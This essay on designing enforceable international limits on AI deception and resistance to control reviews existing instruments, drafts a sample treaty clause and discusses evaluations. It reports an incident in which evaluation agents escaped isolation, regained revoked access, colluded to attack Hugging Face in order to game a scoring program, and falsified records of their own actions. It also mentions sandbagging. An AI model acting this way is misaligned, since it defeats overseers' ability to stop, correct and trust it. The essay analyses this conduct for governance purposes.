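# Enforceable international limits on AI systems that deceive users or resist control

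## What the limits would address, and what international law now provides

Under an enforceable international limit, states would bind themselves and the companies under their jurisdiction to prevent general-purpose AI systems from deceiving users or resisting control, with some means of enforcing the rule. Scientists and campaigners have called for such "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that the law forbids regardless of their benefits. Several international texts on AI address related subjects, but none contains an enforceable limit of this kind.

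A general-purpose AI model, unlike a chess engine, can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The same model may draft letters, write software and summarise contracts, and it may be part of a search engine, a help desk and a programmer's tool. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which means they give the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and the model then takes many steps without a person approving each one.

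Companies from the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models. A United Nations scientific panel on AI cites estimates that the United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. If both countries joined a treaty, it would cover nearly every frontier developer (a company that trains general-purpose AI at or near the most capable level). Without them, it would govern very little.

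### Error, deception, refusal and resistance

Deception here means causing someone to believe something that the system's own information indicates is false. Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant whether a transfer went through, and the assistant says yes when the transfer failed. The assistant has made an error if it relied on an outdated record, but it has deceived the customer if the record available to it showed the failure. An investigator can apply this definition without a theory of whether machines have intentions, by trying to establish what information the system had and what it led the person to believe. The definition also covers some true statements. If the record shows that the transfer failed and the assistant replies, "The bank received your transfer order on Monday," the statement may be accurate, but the customer will probably conclude that the money has moved.

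A refusal does neither kind of damage. If an assistant declines to discuss the transfer, the customer knows she is uninformed and can call the bank. Refusals can be unhelpful and sometimes harmful, but the bank can still correct or replace a system that refuses.

An AI system resists control when it acts to prevent or undo an authorised person's attempt to stop, correct, restrict or monitor it. If the bank's engineer cuts the assistant off from the payment network and the assistant restores the connection, that is resistance, even if the assistant openly reports having done so. Ignoring a thief's order to switch off the fraud alarm is not resistance, because the thief isn't authorised to give that order. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system.

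A limit on an AI system can apply to its capability, meaning what it can do when someone tries to get it to, or to its propensity, meaning how often it does something in ordinary conditions without anyone asking. Developers measure both with structured tests called evaluations. Almost any fluent model can deceive if a user tells it to play a con artist, so a limit on deception has to apply mainly to propensity, which is harder to measure.

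### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the test in an environment isolated from the internet, with certain safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents running on these models got out of the isolated environment and reached the public internet, starting on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had intended neither the escape nor the intrusion. An unreleased research model trained for persistence was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells commercially, played a smaller part.

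On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that was later traced to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe. It did not detect suspicious activity inside its own network until 19 July. It connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating through unapproved channels and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an evaluation of the same kind, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

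OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

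METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. Many of them had received tasks that had no solution because of an unintended flaw in the test, and they were looking for a way to make the program accept a cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they expected the cheating research to be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They gained nothing by it, since OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make the check they were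 trying to defeat.

The incident fits the definition of resisting control fairly well, because agents undid a restriction that authorised people had imposed, whether or not any agent intended to defy them. On 5 and 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI staff took a compromised internal service offline, revoked the agents' access to it and tightened restrictions. By 8 July, agents had regained contact with one another and their route to the internet.

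Deception fits less well, because a prohibition that covered only misleading people might miss most of the record falsification METR found. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying some entries, on a small scale in every case METR saw. But the reasoning METR read was about fooling the scoring program. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". People nevertheless rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

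The incident also did not amount to loss of control, because people could still stop the system, although from 8 to 19 July they did not realise how much there was to stop. OpenAI reported that the research model's workloads had been shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model.

This case does not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary products, because the models ran with reduced safeguards on a test that rewards breaking into things. METR's account is also limited. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, METR could not question the research model, and the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.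 But the facts that matter most for a treaty do not depend on METR's reading of motive. OpenAI itself reports that its systems broke into another company without instruction, calls the episode a "warning shot", and expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. On 1 July, days before the break-in, the UN panel had warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating.

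### How international rules bind

International law binds states, and for the most part only with their consent. States usually consent to a treaty in two stages. A government first signs the treaty, which signals support, and later makes the state a party by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signature alone obliges a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they bind anyone as treaties.

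Companies do not join treaties, so a treaty binds OpenAI or its competitors only when a state that has joined turns its obligations into domestic law. The European Union's AI Act is EU legislation, not an international agreement, but it shows how law can bind these companies. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, which outlaws one specific deception. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators, and the most advanced models face closer oversight for risks including loss of human control. Companies that do not comply face fines based on a percentage of their worldwide annual turnover.

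A declaration records what governments say they intend to do. A government that ignores it breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer.

### The instruments that exist

The two best-known international texts on advanced AI are declarations. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023, as did the European Union. It acknowledges that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or not, and mentions problems of control. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration. In a companion statement, ministers included in their list of severe risks a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, including through manipulation and deception. They promised to work on thresholds for such risks but made no commitment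 to prohibit anything.

The only text in treaty form is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's status list, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. The EU's ratification was still the only one on that date. The convention needs five to enter into force, and at least three of the remaining four must come from Council member states, which the EU is not. A waiting period of at least three months then follows, so these four ratifications in December 2026 would bring the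 treaty into force in April 2027.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law", meaning law that is legally binding in form but so far mostly a signal in practice. Governments gain some reputation by signing, and the text is broad enough that signing forces no immediate change at home. Portfolio gives as one reason for delay that entry into force would start the work of a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of member governments that would interpret the convention and oversee its implementation. The Conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

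Even once in force, the convention would leave large gaps. Article 3 requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For other private actors, which do nearly all frontier development, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's purpose, and it may choose how. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to companies, the EU through the AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover matters of national defence.

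The convention also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption bears directly on the events of July, because the model that led the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A lawyer could argue that the exception applies because the agents obtained some private data, but that argument would rest on the privacy breach. The agents' escape from their restrictions would not be enough on its own. The convention's general obligations also do not name any behaviour that an AI system must not show. They require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" on such matters as dignity, transparency and accountability. Article 16 goes a little further by requiring each party to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or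 a ban, but each party decides for itself.

The United Nations has created two bodies on AI, neither of which makes rules. The General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Their full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. At the panel's first meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres contrasted its scientific mandate with the policy work of an earlier advisory body (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel's work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for discussion whose first session the UN scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of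 ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics and civil society as participants.

The panel may still matter to a future limit, because states that disagree about rules can sometimes agree on facts. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a release in which the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior". The panel also warns that governments need evidence to make good rules, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the panel's finding that more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines already exist, but hardly anyone tests whether they work.

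### What "enforceable" requires

An enforceable limit needs a testable rule, a way to detect breaches, a body that decides whether one has occurred, and a consequence when one has. The July incident shows that international law is far from having any of these.

A rule is testable if two competent examiners with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. "AI must remain under human control" is not testable, because nobody can say what would count as a violation. The convention's call for "adequate" transparency and oversight also fails this test, since each party judges adequacy for itself. A rule that forbids a system from restoring its access after an authorised person has revoked it comes much closer to being testable, and an examiner could apply it to the events of 5 to 8 July.

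In July, detection failed even inside OpenAI. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but some of the evidence linking the intrusion to an AI evaluation was on OpenAI's servers. The outside investigators saw the transcripts at OpenAI's invitation and on terms agreed with the company. METR admits that, while drafting its report, it kept in mind that the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. A treaty cannot depend on the suspected party inviting investigators, especially if that party is a foreign government.

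Someone must then have the authority to rule on the facts. METR answered seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI, and none asked whether the company had broken any rule. Settling the facts is harder between states, because a government accused of tolerating a breach will have its own experts and account of what happened.

Finally, consequences have to reach whoever can change the behaviour. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model, delayed training runs and rebuilt parts of its infrastructure, following its own plan. Another developer with a competitor close behind might do less. A regulator can fine such a company or bar it from a market, but neither penalty directly affects a state that declines to police its developers.

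## Writing the prohibition: what counts as deception and as resisting control

Scientists, ministers, legislators and campaigners have all drafted limits on AI deception and resistance to control. None clearly covers a bank's AI assistant that tells a customer a failed transfer went through. Most of the drafters were concerned about the engineers and officials who oversee a system, or the public as a whole, rather than individual users.

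### Whom the existing wordings protect

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. Four of the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concern self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks. The fifth covers only deception about the other four. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. A system that lied to customers about other things would not violate this red line. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes it as a ban on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. The scientists had a good reason to single this out,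 since examiners need test results they can trust to check the other limits. They did not specify how often a system must mislead its examiners before it does so "consistently".

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers deception of a still smaller group, frontier developers. They must report "critical safety incidents", which include a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must also reveal a materially higher risk of catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count, so companies can provoke it in tests without having to report each case.

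The July break-in shows why such phrases matter. Agents falsified records of their own actions during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to elicit hacking, so the exception might not have applied. The words "against the frontier developer" are harder to satisfy, because the reasoning METR read was about fooling a scoring program. OpenAI could argue that the agents deceived no one, and a regulator could reply that the scoring program was part of the developer's monitoring. Both readings are plausible, and the statute gives no way to choose between them.

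The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists deception as one way a system might "evade human oversight", alongside manipulation, getting round safeguards, and copying itself without permission. This is broader than the Californian text because it covers deception of anyone who oversees the system, but it does not cover deception of a customer who has no oversight role.

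European law starts with protections for the user. Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 5, as summarised in *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024), forbids uses including AI that manipulates people's behaviour or exploits their vulnerabilities. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its chairs call it a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A bank customer fits neither group. The bank's assistant satisfies Article 50 once it says it is an AI system, and a false answer about one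 transfer is probably not manipulation under Article 5.

The Code does make one distinction that a treaty drafter can borrow, roughly the one between deception and error. Its list of propensities includes the tendency to manipulate or deceive separately from the tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up.

Existing wordings on control mostly describe an outcome. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. SB 53 includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one route to catastrophe. The words "or user" could cause trouble, since a user who is refused help with a fraud might complain that the model has evaded his control. The Beijing statement has no line about stop orders.

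### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Their statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now has over 300 prominent signatories. It sets no red lines itself because the organisers, from the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, think the definitions should come from talks between scientists and diplomats. They offer examples without endorsing them, including a ban on systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human and a ban on systems that nobody can immediately terminate if people lose meaningful control of them.

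The organisers described two ways to meet the deadline. The UN General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could open treaty talks with a joint ministerial statement. The nearest thing to either is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 and 22 leaders endorsed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the leaders ask for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. They did not offer this as a rule, and it would be untestable as one.

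In a speech in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He would be unlikely to have asked for this if an agreement had been weeks away. The Global Call's deadline will almost certainly pass unmet, and governments have not begun to negotiate the wording of a prohibition.

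### Three properties of a workable red line

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other members of a Forum council suggest judging proposed red lines by their clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. A red line is clear if it defines the behaviour well enough for someone to measure it. Crossing it is obviously unacceptable if doing so causes severe harm and plainly violates what societies accept. A universal red line applies in the same way in every context, place and period.

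They then test their own candidates and find that several fall short. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is hard to make clear, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. Bans on defamation and discrimination don't meet the universality criterion, because countries define both differently. The list also includes bans on copying without permission and on impersonating a human, but no ban on deception in general or on ignoring an order to stop.

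Deception in general does badly on the second property. Suppose a company tells its AI agent to pay up to 12,000 euros for a used van, and the agent tells the seller it can't go above 10,000. The agent has deceived the seller by any ordinary definition, yet people bluff like this every day and few would want a treaty to stop them. Resisting control does better, because it is hard to think of a society that would consider it normal for a machine to undo its owner's restrictions, although societies will disagree about who has the right to impose them.

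*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for limits on how AI systems behave as well as on how people use them. A ban on use could forbid people from telling a system to impersonate someone, but the system would still be able to do it. Under a behavioural limit, the system must not impersonate a human even when a user instructs it to. The main argument for behavioural limits is that fines and criminal penalties come after the harm and "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". Developers should therefore have to show in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will stay within the limits, as the operator of a nuclear plant must do before starting it up.

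The essay considers whether developers of current language models could prove this and concludes that "probably they cannot". Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough, and the models learn by imitating people, who deceive and try to preserve themselves. The essay argues that developers must then find other designs, since the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs. This position is reasonable for catastrophic behaviour but too strict for everyday deception, because a treaty that demanded proof that a system never misleads anyone would outlaw every chatbot now on sale. Few governments would ratify such a treaty, and those that did would probably not apply it.

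### The drafter's choices

A drafter must first decide what the rule forbids. The Beijing scientists chose a capability, writing that no system "should be able to" mislead its overseers. Examiners can test for a capability before a system is released and harms anyone. But capability bans cover a great many systems. The Global Call's example on copying would forbid systems "capable of replicating" without authorisation, which arguably includes any agent that can run commands on a server where its own files are stored. A ban on a propensity, meaning how often a system tends to misbehave, is closer to what people fear, but someone must then set a threshold and decide in which situations to measure it.

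Acts are easier to judge. Nobody needs statistics to establish whether OpenAI's agents regained access that staff had revoked. But a rule against an act is broken only once the act has happened, perhaps inside a company that would prefer not to disclose it. A rule could also apply only after harm occurs. SB 53 does this in part, since it makes loss of control over a model a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Courts know how to establish an injury, and states would find such a rule easy to accept, but the July break-in would probably not have triggered it. For resisting control, a rule based on acts seems best, because an agent that restores its own network access has done something dangerous even if it never uses that access.

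SB 53 and the Beijing wording differ on whether a violation requires intent. SB 53 leans towards requiring it, because the model must use deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, which suggests a purpose. The Beijing wording refers only to the effect on designers and regulators. The July case favours leaving intent out, despite the objection that the law would then treat a malfunction like a fraud. METR judged why the agents acted by reading their reasoning at OpenAI's invitation, and an inspector from another country would have less evidence. If a violation depended on proving that the agents meant to defy OpenAI, the case might never be resolved, although nobody disputes that they regained their access. When setting penalties, however, a court may well want to know what the people at the company intended.

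Deceiving a user and deceiving an overseer do different damage. If a system falsely tells a customer that her transfer went through, she may lose money, but she will probably find out. If it gives an engineer a false account of what it did overnight, the engineer may leave it running and base every later decision about it on that account. This argues for a rule that covers both kinds of deception but is stricter about deceiving overseers.

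The last choice is between binding the system's design and binding the developer's conduct. Every red line in the Beijing statement takes the form "No AI system should", but a court cannot order a model to do anything, so someone must be responsible for it. The Universal Guidelines for AI, which civil society groups drew up in 2018, contain a "termination obligation" to shut down any system no longer under human control. This is a duty of conduct that arises once control has been lost. The Global Call's example is a rule about design, forbidding the development of systems that nobody could shut down in that situation. An inspector could check compliance before anything goes wrong.

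Conduct rules can also cover deception by developers. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A treaty on deceptive AI would seem inconsistent if it allowed developers to mislead regulators about their systems.

### Can a machine deceive?

Many philosophers hold that to deceive is to mislead on purpose, and there is no agreement on whether an AI model has purposes, or beliefs that it could hide. This leads to the objection that nobody can say what a ban on machine deception prohibits. Related terms such as "loss of control" are also unsettled. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, note that SB 53, the EU's Code and a US Senate bill all address loss of control. Yet policymakers have no "actionable,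 shared understanding" of what it means, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*.

The usual reply is that legislators have never needed a theory of mind to prohibit deception. A company has no mind either, yet consumer law in many countries forbids it to mislead customers, often regardless of whether any employee meant to. Courts look at what the company told people and what it had in its files. The definition of deception used for the bank assistant similarly depends on what information the system had.

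The difficulty then is defining "information". A language model has learned from text that contains most truths along with most popular errors. If all of this counts as the system's information, nearly any false statement contradicts something in it, and error can't be distinguished from deception. A drafter can avoid this by counting only what the system received or looked up for the task at hand, such as documents, database entries, test results and its own record of what it did, all of which an investigator can obtain. But this part of the rule would then not cover a model that gave false medical advice contradicting everything it learned in training, unless its written reasoning showed that it had the right answer. Ordinary product safety law would have to cover such cases.

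An effect on someone's mind is also hard to prove. In December 2025, 76 experts met in London to discuss red lines, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records their disputes over what counts as "material" manipulation and how to show that a system caused a particular psychological harm. Effects differ from person to person and often come late. Several participants feared that industry demands for quantified evidence would prevent anyone from ever acting. This is a serious problem for a rule against manipulation, but less so for a rule about false facts, because investigators can check whether the money left the account or what the assistant's database showed. A limit confined to matters of fact would not cover persuasion by true statements, however skilful or harmful, and states that want to restrict it would need another rule.

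The OECD.AI essay offers a method for the cases in between. Drafters mark where behaviour becomes clearly acceptable and where it becomes clearly unacceptable, then work through examples until the grey area between the two is negligible. According to the essay, this is likely to be harder for "power-seeking", where even asking for more computing time might count, than for self-copying, which consists of identifiable actions.

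### A sample clause and seven cases

A first attempt might simply turn the two definitions into a duty on states:

> Each party shall ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction runs a general-purpose AI system that
>
> (a) causes a person to believe something that the system's own information indicates is false; or
>
> (b) acts to prevent or undo an authorised person's attempt to stop, correct, restrict or monitor it.

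The word "runs" is deliberate. It covers prototypes that a company never releases, which a rule about selling or offering a product would miss.

If the bank assistant reads a record that is an hour out of date and tells the customer that her transfer went through, it has made an honest error, which should be innocent under (a). But the correct entry may have been in a second database that the assistant could have opened and didn't. If "own information" includes everything within reach, the clause would treat this carelessness as deception, so the drafter should limit the term to information the system has "received or retrieved". A developer might then build an assistant that avoids looking, but that is a defect for the bank's regulator to pursue. If the assistant claims to have checked the second database when it did not, the clause still applies, because the claim contradicts the assistant's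 record of its own actions.

A user who asks a model to play a con artist does not believe what the con artist tells him, so (a) does not apply. But people can lose track of what is fiction. Someone who has spent weeks talking to an invented nurse may sincerely ask whether she is a real nurse, and may rely on the answer. An exemption for fiction should therefore cover only what the person addressed has asked for, and should end when that person sincerely asks for the truth. It should not cover a message in the con artist's voice that the user means to send to his grandmother, because she did not ask for the role-play.

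Tests are also a kind of requested performance, and researchers must be able to provoke deception to study it. California's exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour is a good model. But in the July break-in, the effects of OpenAI's test spread outside it, which suggests adding a condition that the effects be contained.

The first draft is too narrow to cover every case in which a system hides a failed task. Suppose a programming agent's code fails its checks, but the agent tells its user that everything works. The agent breaches (a) if the user believes the report, but not if he is suspicious and checks for himself, because it has then caused no false belief. "Causes a person to believe" should therefore become "is likely to mislead a person". The agent might also send no report and instead edit the log of failed checks, which only another program will read that night. It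 would then have made no statement to anyone. The July records show that this is realistic, so the clause should separately prohibit falsifying, deleting or hiding the records that people use to oversee a system.

A telephone company might instruct its voice agent to call itself Anna and, if a caller asks, to insist that she is a person. The agent's instructions and their setting make plain that it is software, so (a) applies, and the company's order should be no defence. A harder case is an agent that never claims to be human but has a warm voice and sighs between sentences. Callers will draw the wrong conclusion, and an examiner will struggle to identify a statement that misled them. The duty to disclose in Article 50 of the AI Act handles this case more neatly. The OECD.AI essay would go further and forbid a system ever to claim to be a real person, but that would also rule out role-play.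 It seems enough to require a system to disclose at the start that it is software, and never to deny it to someone who sincerely asks.

A system should be allowed to refuse an unlawful order, and (b) narrowly permits this. If a branch manager tells the bank's assistant to move a client's savings into his own account and it declines, it is not resisting control, because he has not tried to stop, correct, restrict or monitor it. But he might then call his order a "correction" and the refusal resistance. The clause should state explicitly that a system may refuse a task or openly object to an order.

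It should not extend that freedom to orders to stop. Suppose the same manager, whom the bank has authorised to switch the assistant off, does so to prevent it from reporting him. The assistant should still comply, because a system allowed to ignore wrongful stop orders must decide for itself which ones are wrongful, and if its judgement is bad, people need to be able to switch it off. The bank and the police can deal with the manager after the assistant is off. This argument is weaker where the authorities are themselves the wrongdoers, and it will not fully reassure a government that fears how others would use obedient machines. But a general right of AI systems to stay on would be much harder to contain.

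A clause that forbids only acts to prevent or undo a stop would miss an agent that ignores the command, such as one that finishes deleting old files after an engineer orders it to stop. The clause must therefore also forbid continuing after a stop command. Yet an instant halt can be dangerous, for instance when a payment has left one account and not reached the other. An exception for when it is "unsafe to stop" would leave that decision to the system. It is better to let the operator set a shutdown procedure beforehand and allow the system to complete only that. A system may also never receive the command because a connection has failed. It has defied no one, but people still cannot stop it, so the operator should have to keep a means of stopping it that works without its cooperation.

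Finally, a system might copy itself to another server without permission. If nobody has forbidden this, (b) does not cover it, because there is no restriction to undo. The Beijing statement fills this gap with a rule that no system should copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring assistance goes too far, because cloud services automatically start extra copies of a model when demand rises, and agents often start other agents to share the work. An engineer has approved the arrangement in general, but nobody assists with each copy. The clause should forbid copying beyond what an authorised person has allowed in advance.

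With these changes, and with the stricter treatment of deceived overseers, the clause might read:

> 1. Each party shall prohibit anyone under its jurisdiction from running a general-purpose AI system that
>
> (a) misleads an authorised person about what it can do or has done, or falsifies, deletes or hides records that people use to oversee it;
>
> (b) continues after an authorised person orders it to stop, except to complete a shutdown procedure its operator set in advance;
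>
> (c) acts to prevent or undo an authorised person's attempt to stop, correct, restrict or monitor it; or
>
> (d) copies itself, or starts further copies, beyond what an authorised person has allowed in advance.
>
> 2. Each party shall require anyone who runs such a system to
>
> (a) keep below an agreed rate the cases in which it is likely to mislead a person about a fact, contrary to information it has received or retrieved or to the record of its own actions;
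>
> (b) ensure that it tells people at the outset that it is an AI system, and never denies this to someone who sincerely asks; and
>
> (c) keep a means of stopping it that works without its cooperation.
>
> 3. A system may refuse a task or object openly to an order, provided that it obeys an order to stop.
>
> 4. Paragraphs 1(a) and 2(a) do not cover fiction or role-play that the person addressed has asked for, until that person sincerely asks for the truth. Paragraphs 1 and 2(a) do not cover a test designed to elicit the behaviour in question, as long as its effects stay inside the test.
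>
> 5. An authorised person is someone whom the developer, the operator or the law has put in charge of controlling the system. An instruction to deceive is not a defence.

The first two paragraphs set different standards as a compromise with the limits of current technology. If developers cannot prove that a model never misleads a user, an absolute ban would put every state in breach on the first day, so paragraph 2(a) uses a rate. Paragraph 1 allows no cases, which is demanding, but developers have more ways to comply with it because they can keep logs where a system cannot alter them and control its access to servers from outside. In July such barriers failed at one of the best-funded developers in the world, so a flat ban would certainly produce violations. Paragraph 1(a) is also hard to enforce when a system hides what it can do, because this leaves no record like the logs that can be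 compared with a false report about past actions.

The clause still covers the agent haggling over the van, because the agent's instructions contradict what it told the seller. A drafter could exempt bargaining over price, but sellers of financial products would ask for the same exemption. It may be wiser to count the bluff within the agreed rate and let regulators ignore it.

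## Testing whether a system crosses the limit

The sample clause allows misleading statements to users up to an agreed rate, but it never allows a system to defy a stop order. An examiner therefore has to estimate how often the system misleads users and search for any case in which it defies a stop order. Evaluations can do both, though they are much better at finding violations than at showing that there are none.

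### From situations to a rate

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the bank's assistant misleads customers about their transfers in more than one conversation in 10,000. She first chooses situations to test. Some should be routine, such as a customer asking about a transfer that went through. Others should give the assistant a reason to mislead, such as a failed transfer when the bank has told it to keep complaints down. She then runs the assistant many times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question truthfully once and falsely the next. She also needs a variety of situations, because 30,000 runs of one situation would show only how the assistant behaves in that situation.

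A person or another AI model then grades each transcript by comparing what the assistant told the customer with the records it had. The regulator divides the number of misleading conversations by the total to get an estimated rate, then compares it with the permitted rate, allowing for chance variation in her sample.

The choice of test situations can reverse the result. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In Astra's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming tool. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack in a simulated hacking exercise, according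 to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings may be correct, since a model can behave better at everyday programming and worse when trying to break into something.

A developer that chooses the situations in which its system is tested can largely determine the result, so a treaty should give that choice to someone else. For everyday deception, the fairest method is probably to draw situations at random from real conversations. For resistance to control, examiners should test the situations where they most expect to find it.

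### Separating lies from ignorance

If the assistant tells a customer something false, the grader must decide whether it deceived her or made an error. This is fairly easy when the relevant facts are in a database. For facts the model learned in training, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally.

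Each item in MASK concerns a fact that researchers can verify, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. For instance, it might have to write a press statement for a client whom the true figure would embarrass. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the fact three times without any pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If these answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. If not, they record that it has no belief. Another AI model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

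In this test, a model lies when its claim under pressure contradicts its belief. Suppose the poverty rate was 11.4 per cent, but a model writes 4 per cent in the client's press statement. If it answers 11.4 per cent when asked neutrally, it has lied. If it says 4 per cent in every neutral conversation too, it is wrong but honest.

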